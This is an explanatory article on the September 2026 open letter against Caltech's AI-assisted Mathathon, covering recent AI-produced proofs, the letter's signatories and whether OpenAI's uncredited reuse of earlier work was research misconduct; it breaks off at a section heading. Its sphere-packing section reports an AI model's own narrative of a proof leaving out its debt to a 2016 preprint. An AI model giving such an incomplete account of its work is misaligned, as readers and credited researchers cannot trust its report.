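# The September 2026 open letter against the Caltech Mathathon

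## The Mathathon and the AI results that preceded it

The Caltech Mathathon was a mathematics contest that undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) planned for October 2026. Teams would spend a weekend using AI models to work on unsolved math problems. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI companies, agreed to supply the models. On September 10, 2026, mathematicians at Caltech and elsewhere published the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which asked the students to suspend the event and accused AI companies of research misconduct. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship the same day. Jeff Young's episode of the podcast Learning Curve, *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*, uses the contest to introduce a larger fight over the future of mathematics. That fight had grown quickly over the preceding four months, as AI systems began to settle well-known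 problems.

The name "Mathathon" joins "mathematics" to "hackathon", an intense contest, usually held over a weekend, in which teams of programmers build something from scratch and show it to judges. According to the Caltech Mathathon organizers' website, nobody had ever held one for research-level mathematics. A weekend is long enough to build a rough piece of software, but open problems, which are mathematical questions that nobody has yet settled, have often resisted specialists for decades. Many open problems are conjectures, statements that mathematicians believe are true but have not proved. A conjecture can be settled by a proof or by a counterexample, a single case in which the statement fails.

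### The event as planned

The organizers wanted to give a hundred teams 40 hours each to solve open conjectures or build new theory using frontier models, the most capable AI systems at the time. On the website, they promised the "top math talent worldwide", but the letter's signatories expected many participants to be undergraduates.

The sponsors mainly contributed AI credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models. AI companies charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and a $20,000 credit covers $20,000 of use at list price. Providing that credit presumably costs the company less than $20,000. McKay (2026), in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech ‘Mathathon’*, put each team's share at $20,000, as did the letter. A hundred such shares total $2 million, the amount Anthropic and OpenAI had together promised.

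First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave each of five systems 24 hours in early October to work on ten problems whose known solutions ran to at most 12 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly at a cost of $36. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on the same model, answered nine correctly for $1,888. One Mathathon team's $20,000 budget could have paid for the ProofCouncil run ten times. This comparison somewhat overstates what the budget can achieve, since those problems already had short solutions, while an old open problem can remain unsolved after any amount of computing.

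After the 40 hours, the teams were to defend their results before leading mathematicians, who would judge how well the teams understood their own work. The organizers included the defense as a safeguard, since a team could in principle get a correct proof from a model without knowing why it worked. The judges would award prizes at the event for the most promising and best-explained results, and a second round of prizes would follow once the mathematical community had had time to verify them.

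Verification in mathematics is slow. An author usually first posts a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, often on the server arXiv. In peer review, a journal asks independent experts to check the paper before accepting it, which can take months and sometimes years. On their home page, the organizers gave no date for the second round and did not name the people who would check the results. According to the letter, the rules also did not require teams to post their results on arXiv afterwards.

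### How the plan changed

An early version of the website gave the dates as October 9–11 and the prize pool as "$1M+" in AI credits, or more than $10,000 a team. It listed ten supporters, starting with Anthropic and then expMath, a program on AI for mathematics at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The other eight included the AI coding company Cognition and the venture capital firm 8VC, but not OpenAI.

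By the time of the letter, the start had been postponed three weeks to October 30, the credits had risen to $2 million, and OpenAI had become a sponsor. OpenAI was almost certainly added to the list of sponsors between August 23 and September 10, and presumably not at the very end of that period, since collecting signatures took time. An early version of the website does not list OpenAI, and it cannot be older than August 23 because it cites an AI result of that day. This version almost certainly predates the letter, because it gives the start date as October 9, whereas the letter and McKay, writing on September 11, both give October 30. It also contains a question that the letter quotes and that had been replaced by the time McKay wrote. OpenAI's absence alone would not date this version, because after September 10 the website again showed only Anthropic as a top sponsor.

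The credits roughly doubled when a second large sponsor joined. McKay reported only the joint total and noted that the split was unclear, so the increase doesn't establish that each company gave a million dollars. LAist's *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) still described a two-day competition at the end of September, which is consistent with the 40 hours.

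### The organizers' questions and the results they cited

On the early website, the organizers said they wanted to answer two questions: how much AI could shorten the path from an idea to a peer-reviewed publication, and "What is the role of a mathematician when AI can solve conjectures faster?" The contest could have produced some evidence on the first, but only after journals had reviewed the results, long after the weekend. The letter's signatories objected to the second question's assumption that AI is faster. By September 11, the event had a milder guiding question about how to use AI responsibly to "augment human understanding of mathematics".

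The organizers cited three recent results by AI to justify both of their original questions. Some of the results had been checked much more thoroughly than others.

The oldest result, from May 20, disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Mathematicians outside OpenAI had reviewed the argument.

The second, dated August 1, was the first explicit example of a non-sofic group. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, like the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if reshufflings of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. For 27 years nobody had produced a group that was not sofic. OpenAI published this result, one of ten it announced that day, with a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Such a check rules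 out gaps in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, and a formal proof can be close to unreadable.

The August 23 result concerned the six-sphere, the six-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a ball. If correct, it shows that one can consistently cover this space with complex-number coordinates, which would settle a question that had been open for 78 years. The result appeared on a list of groundbreaking progress, although the organizers marked it "unverified".

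### The unit-distance conjecture

The Erdős result is the easiest of these to explain and best shows what had changed. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives more. A 100 × 100 grid has 10,000 points and 19,800 such pairs, because nearly every point has four neighbors one unit away and each pair is shared by two points.

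Rescaling the grid gives more unit pairs. A point can have neighbors at distance 1 in only 4 directions, but at distance 5 in 12, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so three steps in one direction and four at right angles cover the same distance as five steps straight. Shrinking the grid so that the old distance 5 becomes 1 gives 56,248 unit pairs among the same 10,000 points. Larger grids have room for distances that occur in even more directions, such as 65, which occurs in 36.

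Erdős used this idea to reach a count of about n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks toward zero extremely slowly as n grows, so the count eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n but falls below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton who heard Erdős lecture on the problem several times, wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that this was also the common belief.

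On May 20 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had proved the belief wrong. For some fixed δ > 0, infinitely many sets of n points have at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs. Erdős's grid is a piece of a simple number system, while the new construction uses much larger ones, stacked in what number theorists call an unramified tower. A group of mathematicians then simplified and verified the argument, according to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a paper on a system of many AI agents. Soon afterwards the mathematician Will Sawin found an explicit value for the exponent 1+δ, which Senger (2026) gives as 1.014114 in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

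That is a tiny improvement in practice. If one ignores constant factors, n^0.014114 reaches 2 only when n is about 2 × 10²¹, which is too large for the difference to show in any drawing. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, so any fixed gain in the exponent disproves it. Erdős's broader question of how large the count can get is still open. The best upper bound is of the order of n^(4/3), and the true exponent may lie anywhere between the two bounds.

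Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, called it "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself; Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes both. These comments came from mathematicians to whom OpenAI had given early access and whose reactions it published. Several of them also pointed out that a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, since it would probably have needed new insights that mathematicians could use elsewhere, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model used familiar tools, and only their use on this problem seems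 to have been new, as Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, conceded. Jacob Tsimerman, also of Toronto, attributed the machine's advantage to its ability to persist with long and unpromising lines of attack that would overwhelm a person.

OpenAI had used an internal model that no student could have rented. *Stellar Colosseum* reports a later run on the same problem by its own system, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model and had no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system had produced a 22-page draft with the same central architecture as OpenAI's solution. The researchers knew when they chose the problem that the conjecture was false, which a Mathathon team would not have known about its own problem. Still, their position was much closer than OpenAI's to that of a team with a large budget of AI credits, and their result makes the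 organizers' premise look less fanciful than it would have a year earlier.

### Chronology, May to September 11, 2026

- **May 20:** OpenAI announces the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture.
- **June 10:** First Proof releases the results of its second test, in which four AI systems tried ten research-level problems. They fall short of top mathematicians, Nature reports.
- **July 22:** The Conversation publishes Melissa Lee's article on a short social media post that declared the Jacobian conjecture, an old statement about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, to be false. The date comes from the references of *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).
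- **August 1:** OpenAI publishes ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the non-sofic group among them.
- **August 23:** The date that the Mathathon's organizers give for the six-sphere result.
- **August 23 or later:** The Mathathon website announces the event for October 9–11, with Anthropic as a sponsor. OpenAI joins before September 10, and the start moves to October 30.
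- **Week of September 7:** OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and a dispute over credit follows.
- **September 10:** The mathematicians publish their letter. Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, announces that the company will no longer sponsor the event.
- **September 11:** Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal issue a declaration of their own, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

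## Who wrote the letter, who signed it and what it asked for

After briefly introducing the Mathathon, the signatories spent three paragraphs criticizing AI companies in general. They argued that the companies treat research mathematics as advertising and race one another to announce proofs of famous conjectures. New results appear on social media every week, often badly explained, and can damage the careers of people working on the same problems. Mathematicians who prove a theorem also give talks about it, explain their methods, train students who can take the work further, and try not to beat a colleague who is about to finish. The signatories said the companies had done none of this and had left mathematicians to check and explain the results without pay or credit.

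The signatories described this as research misconduct without defining the term. Their only reference for it was a link to a Scientific American article in which experts had made the same charge against OpenAI.

A single paragraph then applies the letter's general argument to the contest. The signatories argued that teams would produce AI-generated mathematics in a weekend and other people would spend weeks or months checking it. They also argued that the companies would take credit for the work of talented undergraduates. Mathematicians already working on the same problems might have to drop their projects, they said, even if their approaches would have taught the field more. The signatories also objected to the $20,000 in AI credits per team, because they saw no reasonable future in which every research mathematician would get that much to prove a result.

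The letter ends with five concerns and a request. The concerns were:

- Teams would produce slop mathematics, the letter's name for hastily made AI results that others must check. Undergraduates might lack the expertise to verify what a model had given them.
- The event would give AI companies more financial and social leverage over mathematics, and participants were unlikely to learn to look critically at the companies or their tools.
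- Forty hours is too short to understand a problem deeply, solve it and explain the solution.
- The event would spread false ideas about mathematical research.
- A close association with Anthropic and OpenAI could hurt the reputations of participants at the very start of their careers.

The organizers could have met some of these objections without canceling the event. They could have required a preprint from every team, allowed more time or looked for other sponsors. The concern about corporate influence also needs qualification, because the companies did not come up with the contest. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, the students asked Anthropic for $1 million in credits and expected to be offered perhaps $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full amount, and OpenAI then pledged the same. The companies could still gain influence through the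 contest, but the letter's word "intrusion" doesn't describe this history well.

### The request and the earlier offers

The signatories called on the student organizers to suspend the event and, in the letter's last sentence, to abandon it entirely. Although they aimed most of their criticism at Anthropic and OpenAI, they asked nothing of either company or of Caltech's administration, presumably because a handful of undergraduates were easier to persuade.

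Before the letter, people at Caltech and elsewhere had taken their concerns to the organizers, and some of the signatories had suggested ways to restructure the Mathathon. They described the responses as "inadequate and unacceptable", but did not say what they had proposed or how the organizers had replied.

The only concrete proposal in Quanta Magazine's account came from Mayla Ward, a Caltech graduate student who had signed the letter. In talks that began after the letter, she suggested that teams look for new proofs of old results, so her proposal doesn't show what the organizers had turned down earlier. They may have refused modest changes, or the signatories may have asked for something close to cancellation. Either way, the earlier exchange was probably brief, because the organizers launched their website no earlier than August 23 and the signatories had submitted the letter for publication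 by September 8, at most 16 days later.

### Authorship

Quanta Magazine reported on October 22 that Tasmin Chu, a PhD student in mathematics at Caltech, drafted the letter. Quanta credits only Chu, though other early signers may well have helped with the text. The first four names on the letter are Chu, Benjamin Reynolds, Dylan King and Zachary Glaser, all Caltech PhD students, but the names are listed in order of signing, so the list doesn't show who wrote it.

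Chu studies percolation theory, which concerns how connected clusters form in random networks, and directs a Caltech summer program for high school students. Tran described the program for the university's magazine in *Summer of Math Shows Local High Schoolers How to Think Like Mathematicians*. More than a month before the letter, Chu had made much of its general case in *Mathematicians need to act* (2026), a response to the August 1 news that an OpenAI model had constructed a non-sofic group. Chu called the result impressive, wrote that it had "ruined my morning", and urged mathematicians not to collaborate with AI companies for the foreseeable future.

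Several of the letter's arguments appear there at greater length. Chu argued that the main goal of mathematics is human understanding, that AI companies gain financially from each announcement, and that their success depends on mathematicians who verify and write up the results. In August, Chu saw this dependence as a source of bargaining power, since mathematicians could refuse to do the work, while the September letter described the same work as unpaid labor.

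By August 12 Chu's blog had three long posts, according to *News, rumors, gossip*, an entry in the mathematician Michael Harris's newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. In one, Chu called for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. Another ended with three prescriptions for mathematicians: do not work for AI companies, refuse all gifts and partnerships from them, and use language models for mathematics judiciously or not at all. The second would rule out any contest that ran on donated credits, so Chu, at least, would probably not have accepted any restructuring that kept Anthropic and OpenAI as sponsors.

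The letter asks less of mathematicians than these posts do. It calls for critical engagement with the companies and their tools, but not for a moratorium or a boycott. It was meant to gather hundreds of signatures, so it had to suit the many mathematicians who use AI in their own research. Harris had lunch with four colleagues one day at a conference in Utah that August, and all four were paying for AI services and using them in their work.

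The letter, however, is more dismissive of AI's abilities than its drafter had been. The signatories called it "empirically dubious" that AI can solve conjectures faster than mathematicians. In August Chu had predicted that humans would lose a direct competition at proving theorems, possibly within two to five years. Chu also said of a proof in progress that another mathematician who heard the idea would need three to six months to write it up, while a frontier model might do it for about $200. These statements are compatible with the letter, because writing up a known strategy is easier than finding one, and the prediction was about future AI.

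Chu's figures also weaken the letter's point about money. The August essay put the cost of OpenAI's results at roughly $2,000. If that is right, a mathematician would need far less than $20,000 to compete, although even $2,000 is a lot for a researcher without a grant.

The August posts also affect how to read the letter's warning about reputations. The damage would have come mainly from other mathematicians, including people who agreed with the letter, which makes the warning partly a threat, whether or not the signatories meant it as one. Chu had written that communities ostracize members who behave badly, and had compared collaboration with AI companies to breaking a strike. One of the speakers in Utah told Harris that at least five of the young participants thought colleagues who chose to work with AI labs deserved to be shamed. That account is secondhand and concerns very few people,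 but it suggests that the risk to the Mathathon's participants was real.

### Who could sign

The letter was open to the whole Caltech community and to the mathematical research community from PhD students upward. The Caltech community included undergraduates, graduate students, faculty, researchers and the staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA center that Caltech manages. Headlines about "771 mathematicians" were therefore inexact, since a Caltech chemistry student or a spacecraft engineer could also sign.

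They may have been roughly right. The first 35 signatories all listed an academic position of PhD student or higher, and none listed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. But those 35 are less than 5% of the 771 signatories, and the first people to sign such a letter are the least likely to be typical.

The rules also barred undergraduates at other universities from signing the letter, although they could apply to compete in the Mathathon. The signatories wrote a good deal about protecting young mathematicians, but these students' absence from the list is not evidence of what they thought, because they could not sign.

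### The first 35 names

The early signatories held a wide range of ranks. In the table, "professors" includes assistant, associate and junior professors, and "country" means the country of the signatory's institution.

| Position | US | UK | France | Germany | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Postdocs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Professors | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
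| Other posts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 35 |

The letter began as a local protest at Caltech but soon drew signatories from outside it. Eight of the first ten signatories were Caltech PhD students. Antoine Song, the only Caltech professor among the 35 signatories, signed twelfth, and none of the 23 people who signed after him listed a current position at Caltech.

The best-known early signatory is Peter Scholze, a 2018 Fields Medalist and a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, who signed 34th. Silicon Reckoner had already cited him in August on AI's "strongly negative" effects on humanity, democracy and the planet. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge postdoc who publicly criticized OpenAI's August results, signed 23rd.

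Fournier-Facio works on group theory, the field of the non-sofic result, and so do many of the other early signatories. The list gives a field only for Henry Wilton, Professor of Topology & Group Theory at Cambridge, but the fields of many of the others can be identified from their published research. At least nine of the 35 work largely on groups or on how groups act on other objects: David Fisher, Roman Sauer, Alessandro Sisto, Wilton, Waltraud Lederle, Matthew Cordes, Fournier-Facio, François Le Maître and Elia Fioravanti. Eight of them are among the 14 signatories listed from 13th to 26th. Group theory is one field among dozens, so nine of 35 is far more than one would expect by chance.

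Group theorists may have signed partly because AI had just reached their own field, but the order of signatures would look much the same if people had simply passed the letter on to colleagues. Three of the early signatories were at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and four were at Cambridge. All five from French institutions signed between 24th and 32nd. Chu had attended a conference in Austin in March on sofic groups and a related problem, and so presumably knew people in the field before the August result. Number theorists such as Scholze and Ila Varma were also among the first 35, so the early signatories were not all from one specialty.

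### Publication and the later totals

The letter circulated as a Google document and also appeared on Proofs and Prompts, a new website that posts submissions on AI and mathematics under their writers' names. The site's editors may give both the date they received a piece and the date they posted it, as in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), which explains some of the confusion about when the letter came out. They received the letter on September 8 and posted it on September 10, with 771 names. Reports that it was public on September 9 presumably refer to the Google document.

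The site's editors did not side with the letter. They posted the organizers' reply the same day, as the links in Learning Curve's episode notes show. Later in September they ran a piece by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, who wrote that the Fields medalists' objections to AI "will not age well". The site also published *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, in which Hairer (2026) defended joining an advisory group on mathematics and AI that grew out of OpenAI's response to those medalists. In October it published *Free Inquiry in Mathematics*, in which Sinclair (2026) argued that people may explore mathematics with a machine for fun, without permission from companies or professional mathematicians.

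The number of signatures grew after September 10, but the later totals conflict. In the same article, Quanta Magazine reported "several thousand" signatures and quoted Brian Zhao, a Mathathon organizer, as saying that two thousand mathematicians had signed. Zhao's figure is probably more accurate, because an organizer had little reason to exaggerate the opposition and Quanta might have confused the letter with the Fields medalists' declaration, which had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. About 2,000 signatures would be over two and a half times the number on September 10.

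Any of these totals is enough to show that the objection was shared beyond a few Caltech students. They are much weaker evidence of what mathematicians in general thought, because nobody knows how many people read the letter and decided not to sign. Nothing on the list shows that anyone checked who the signatories were. The Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement on AI and mathematics, marked many of its 4,443 listed names as identified by a verified email address or an ORCID, a standard identification number for researchers. The Mathathon letter has no such marks, although well-known mathematicians would probably have noticed and objected if someone had signed for them.

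Signing also meant endorsing the whole letter. Someone who thought 40 hours was too short for serious mathematics could not sign without also accusing AI companies of research misconduct, so we can't tell from the number of signatures how many people would have supported that accusation by itself. Not everyone who signed wanted the event cancelled permanently. Ward signed the letter, which asked the students to abandon the Mathathon, but was soon helping them redesign it.

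Zhao cited a figure for the other side, saying that 2,000 people had applied to take part or judge. That count has the same weaknesses, and applicants also had a chance at valuable AI credits, while signatories had nothing obvious to gain.

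## Whether the companies' conduct was research misconduct

US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The letter's signatories accused AI companies of it in a single sentence, so whether the charge is correct depends on what the term covers and on the article they linked to.

### What counts as misconduct

The federal policy dates from 2000, and each funding agency applies it through its own regulation. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is manipulating materials or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record does not accurately represent the research. Plagiarism is "the appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words without giving appropriate credit". A researcher can commit any of these while proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting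 research.

For a finding of misconduct, the act must also depart significantly from what the relevant research community accepts, and the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The allegation must be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely true than not. Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct.

The Department of Health and Human Services revised its regulation in 2024, and institutions have had to comply with the new version since January 2026. It defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. It excludes disputes over authorship or credit, such as those between former collaborators, from the definition of plagiarism. The department funds mostly medical research, so its wording is only a guide for mathematics. The regulation of the National Science Foundation,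 the main federal funder of mathematics, has the same basic definition of plagiarism and the same tests.

These rules cover research that the federal government funds or has been asked to fund. OpenAI obtained its August results while developing its own model, apparently without federal money, so a federal agency probably could not make a misconduct finding against the company. The definition is still a useful standard because many American universities apply it to all their research, regardless of who funds it.

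The *European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity*, which the academies' federation ALLEA last revised in 2023, covers the same three offenses and adds a long list of other unacceptable practices, including inaccurate or selective citation, misrepresenting research achievements, and denigrating the role of other researchers in publications. It defines plagiarism as using other people's work or ideas without proper credit, and the definition does not mention intent. The code takes effect through the universities and funders that adopt it, so it doesn't bind OpenAI either.

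The American Mathematical Society also has ethical guidelines, which define plagiarism as the "knowing presentation of another person's mathematical discovery as one's own", whether or not the other person has published it. This definition is narrower than the federal one, which also covers reckless copying. But the guidelines include other duties that a mathematician can breach without plagiarizing: to know the work related to one's own, to give appropriate credit, to publish the details of an announced result without unreasonable delay, to correct errors promptly, and to avoid language that suppresses or improperly detracts from the work of others.

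Under the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, anyone who publishes a result as original after learning it from a paper, a lecture or a conversation has committed plagiarism, which the code classes as serious misconduct. The code also asks mathematicians not to claim publicly that they have solved a problem unless they can provide full details in good time.

### The ten results of August 2026

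The signatories linked to *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, a Scientific American article about the ten results OpenAI announced on August 1.

| Subject | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space |
| Binary and spherical codes | Lower ceilings on how many code words, or points on a sphere, can stay a given distance apart |
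| Sofic groups | The first group that is not sofic |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | A disproof: infinitely many different groups share one associated algebra |
| Arithmetic circuits | Higher minimum costs for computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant |
| Quantum games | A proof that the chance of winning every one of many parallel rounds falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | A proof that even a rough approximate solution is hard to compute |
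| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex body whose center of mass is its only interior grid point |
| Multicolor Ramsey numbers | Faster than exponential growth in a coloring problem about triangles |
| Extremal graph theory | Disproofs of two conjectures about networks that avoid given patterns |

OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, states that an internal version of the Astra model found the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also wrote a formal proof of each argument in Lean.

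OpenAI put the cost of the tokens (units of text) needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 at its Sol model's prices. Read literally, that is the total for all ten problems, or about $200 each, but Willison (2026) took it as the cost per problem. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI did not report how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. The figure also does not seem to cover the manuscripts, the formal proofs or staff time, let alone training the model.

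The claim that caused the most trouble was OpenAI's statement that mathematicians had made "no progress on the main result" of any of these problems in at least ten years, and usually far longer. Within a week, Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results had drawn on recent mathematical papers without proper citation. The headline attributes the misconduct charge to "experts", but only one mathematician in the article, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, uses the term. His complaint concerns the sphere-packing result.

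### The sphere-packing bound

In three dimensions, equal balls can fill about 74% of space, as in a grocer's stack of oranges. In high dimensions the best possible density shrinks exponentially, and nobody knows exactly how fast. The paper behind the announcement, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, proves that in d dimensions the density is at most about 2^(−0.6044d). The previous constant in the exponent, 0.5991, had not been improved since 1978. In 1,000 dimensions the change makes the bound about 40 times lower, if one ignores factors that grow more slowly.

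The proof builds on a method that Gorbachev and, independently, Cohn and Elkies developed about 25 years ago. The method uses a function f that is never positive at distances of 1 or more and whose Fourier transform, which rewrites f as a combination of waves, is never negative. If the centers of the balls are at least 1 apart, f can be summed over all pairs of centers, including each center paired with itself. Pairs of different centers add nothing positive, so the total is at most f(0) times the number of centers. Written in terms of waves, the same total is a sum of terms that are never negative, one of which grows with the square of the number of centers. These two estimates would contradict each other if there were too many centers in a given volume, so f gives an upper limit on the density. The 1978 exponent came from a different method, and nobody had known whether the best possible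 f would improve on it in high dimensions. OpenAI's paper settles this by finding the exact exponent that the best f gives, a value that Cohn and several colleagues had conjectured in 2020.

The difficulty is having to control f and its Fourier transform at the same time. The Mellin transform, which breaks a function of distance into powers of the distance, helps. In Mellin form, taking the Fourier transform amounts to a reflection followed by multiplication by a known factor.

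Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, wrote that OpenAI had presented this step as the first new idea of the work, although it already featured prominently in a 2016 preprint that Miller had written with Henry Cohn. A Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned the preprint as the first hit, so finding it would have taken OpenAI's staff seconds.

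Miller located the passage near the top of page 2. That fits a companion document, OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, better than the paper itself, where the Mellin transform first appears on page 3. The companion document is an AI model's account of how each proof developed. It does not describe the step as new, but a reader could easily take it for the model's own idea, since the account was meant to show which ideas had led to the proof. The paper cites textbooks for the formulas, and the August 1 version does not list Cohn and Miller's preprint among the references for that chapter, so the omission was real even if Miller first noticed it in the companion document.

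The importance of the 2016 argument is less clear. Scientific American reported that the proof "hinges" on it. Miller, who was "deeply impressed" by the new bound, put it more mildly, comparing the case to that of an academic who announces a stunning result while plagiarizing "less-critical details". The formulas are standard, and Cohn and Miller's contribution was to apply them to this kind of function. Most of the paper's work comes after that step. The paper shows that certain functions related to f can have very little of their mass near the origin, and then constructs an f that reaches the resulting limit. OpenAI therefore failed to credit a useful step, but it did not take the theorem from Cohn and Miller.

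Miller also told Scientific American that OpenAI was overriding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that the problem seemed "completely systematic". Miller's statement offers only thin evidence for this, namely the missing citation and a complaint that Cohn's work should have come up earlier. Miller stopped looking after barely two pages. Neither of Miller's two possible explanations amounts to deliberate plagiarism. Miller suggested that OpenAI had been careless or that its model could not trace its own sources, and hoped the second was right.

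The references are also evidence against a deliberate omission. The sphere-packing chapter cites more than twenty works, including several by Cohn and two that Miller co-wrote. A company that wanted to hide its reliance on these mathematicians would be unlikely to cite so much of their other work.

### The non-sofic group

In this case the paper did credit its predecessors. The proof assumes that a certain group is sofic and derives a contradiction. The group contains two smaller groups, K and J, and an operation from K and one from J give the same result in either order. K also has a kind of rigidity called property (T). If the whole group were sofic, reshufflings of finite sets would closely approximate K. One can draw each approximation as a network, with lines from each point to the points where K's basic operations move it.

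Gábor Kun proved in 2016 that, after negligible changes, such a network splits into expanders, which are networks without bottlenecks. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom proved that if the network is a single expander, every finite piece of J's multiplication table must also occur in some finite group. OpenAI's construction takes J to be a copy of Thompson's group V, an infinite group that lacks this property. The contradiction would follow at once if the network were a single expander, but Kun's 2016 theorem yields many. Astra's argument closes this gap by matching the separate pieces and extracting one that works.

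On August 4, the news page of the Rényi Institute in Budapest, where Kun works, described the proof and noted that the manuscript names the two earlier theorems as its principal inputs (Rényi Institute, 2026). OpenAI had therefore given this credit before it revised the paper. The model's narration also names Kun and Thom. Fournier-Facio, who later signed the letter, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly. He blamed the "big PR machine", which in his view wanted to sound impressive and did not care about complete accuracy.

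He objected that the papers of 2016 and 2019 show there was no stalemate. OpenAI could answer that it had written "no progress on the main result". That sentence is defensible if read literally, because before August nobody had produced a non-sofic group, and nobody had improved the sphere-packing exponent since 1978. But most readers would have wrongly concluded that both subjects were stagnant. Only seven years earlier, Kun and Thom had proved one of the two theorems that the new proof needed.

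Thom made a potentially more serious complaint in September. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing with ChatGPT the problem of matching expanders, which is the gap that Astra closed. After the August announcement, he asked two OpenAI researchers whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could have reached them while working on the proof. One of them, Mark Sellke, replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom later called the answer unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest, because he thought it dealt only with direct access.

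If OpenAI's model had learned the idea from Thom's private conversations, this would be worse than a missing citation, since the mathematical societies' codes also protect unpublished ideas. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge, gives Thom's argument that removing a user's name from the data does not remove the mathematical idea. The evidence is circumstantial. Thom had switched off the use of his chats for training on June 29, but this did not settle whether earlier chats had been used. He was also surprised that Astra had taken his route, because most researchers favored methods from quantum games, but a model could have found the route in the public papers of 2016 and 2019. Thom did not claim to have proof and asked OpenAI, which alone could check, to disclose the basis for its denial.

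OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts by September 10. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over unpublished research and the company's Navier–Stokes result. While answering questions about that dispute the same week, OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from use of its products had helped improve its models. This makes Thom's question reasonable, but it doesn't show that his chats contributed to the August proof.

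### OpenAI's reply and its corrections

An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The company planned small updates to the paper that week, in line with normal academic practice. Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* dates the revision to August 6.

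OpenAI probably added the missing reference then. flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a harshly critical blog post, notes that the paper cites Cohn and Miller's preprint once, for a preliminary reduction step. If the revision added this citation, OpenAI corrected the omission within five days of publication and three days after Miller's statement. The citation still did not give Miller everything he wanted, because he regards the preprint as the source of a more important idea. No one from the company had answered him by August 16.

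OpenAI also removed the claim about a decade without progress from its announcement, which now describes each result as one that "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". According to flyingpenguin, the page kept its original date and had no note about the change. A visible correction would have been better, since journalists had already repeated the first version.

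Mathematicians kept working with the disputed proof. Fournier-Facio published a new kind of non-sofic group on August 14, and six days later Kun and Thom posted a paper that strengthened part of the argument. In October Thom co-wrote another paper, based on a construction he had reworked from an AI-generated argument. The critics wanted proper credit for earlier work, and they evidently did not consider the result itself tainted.

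### Whether a machine's uncited reuse is plagiarism

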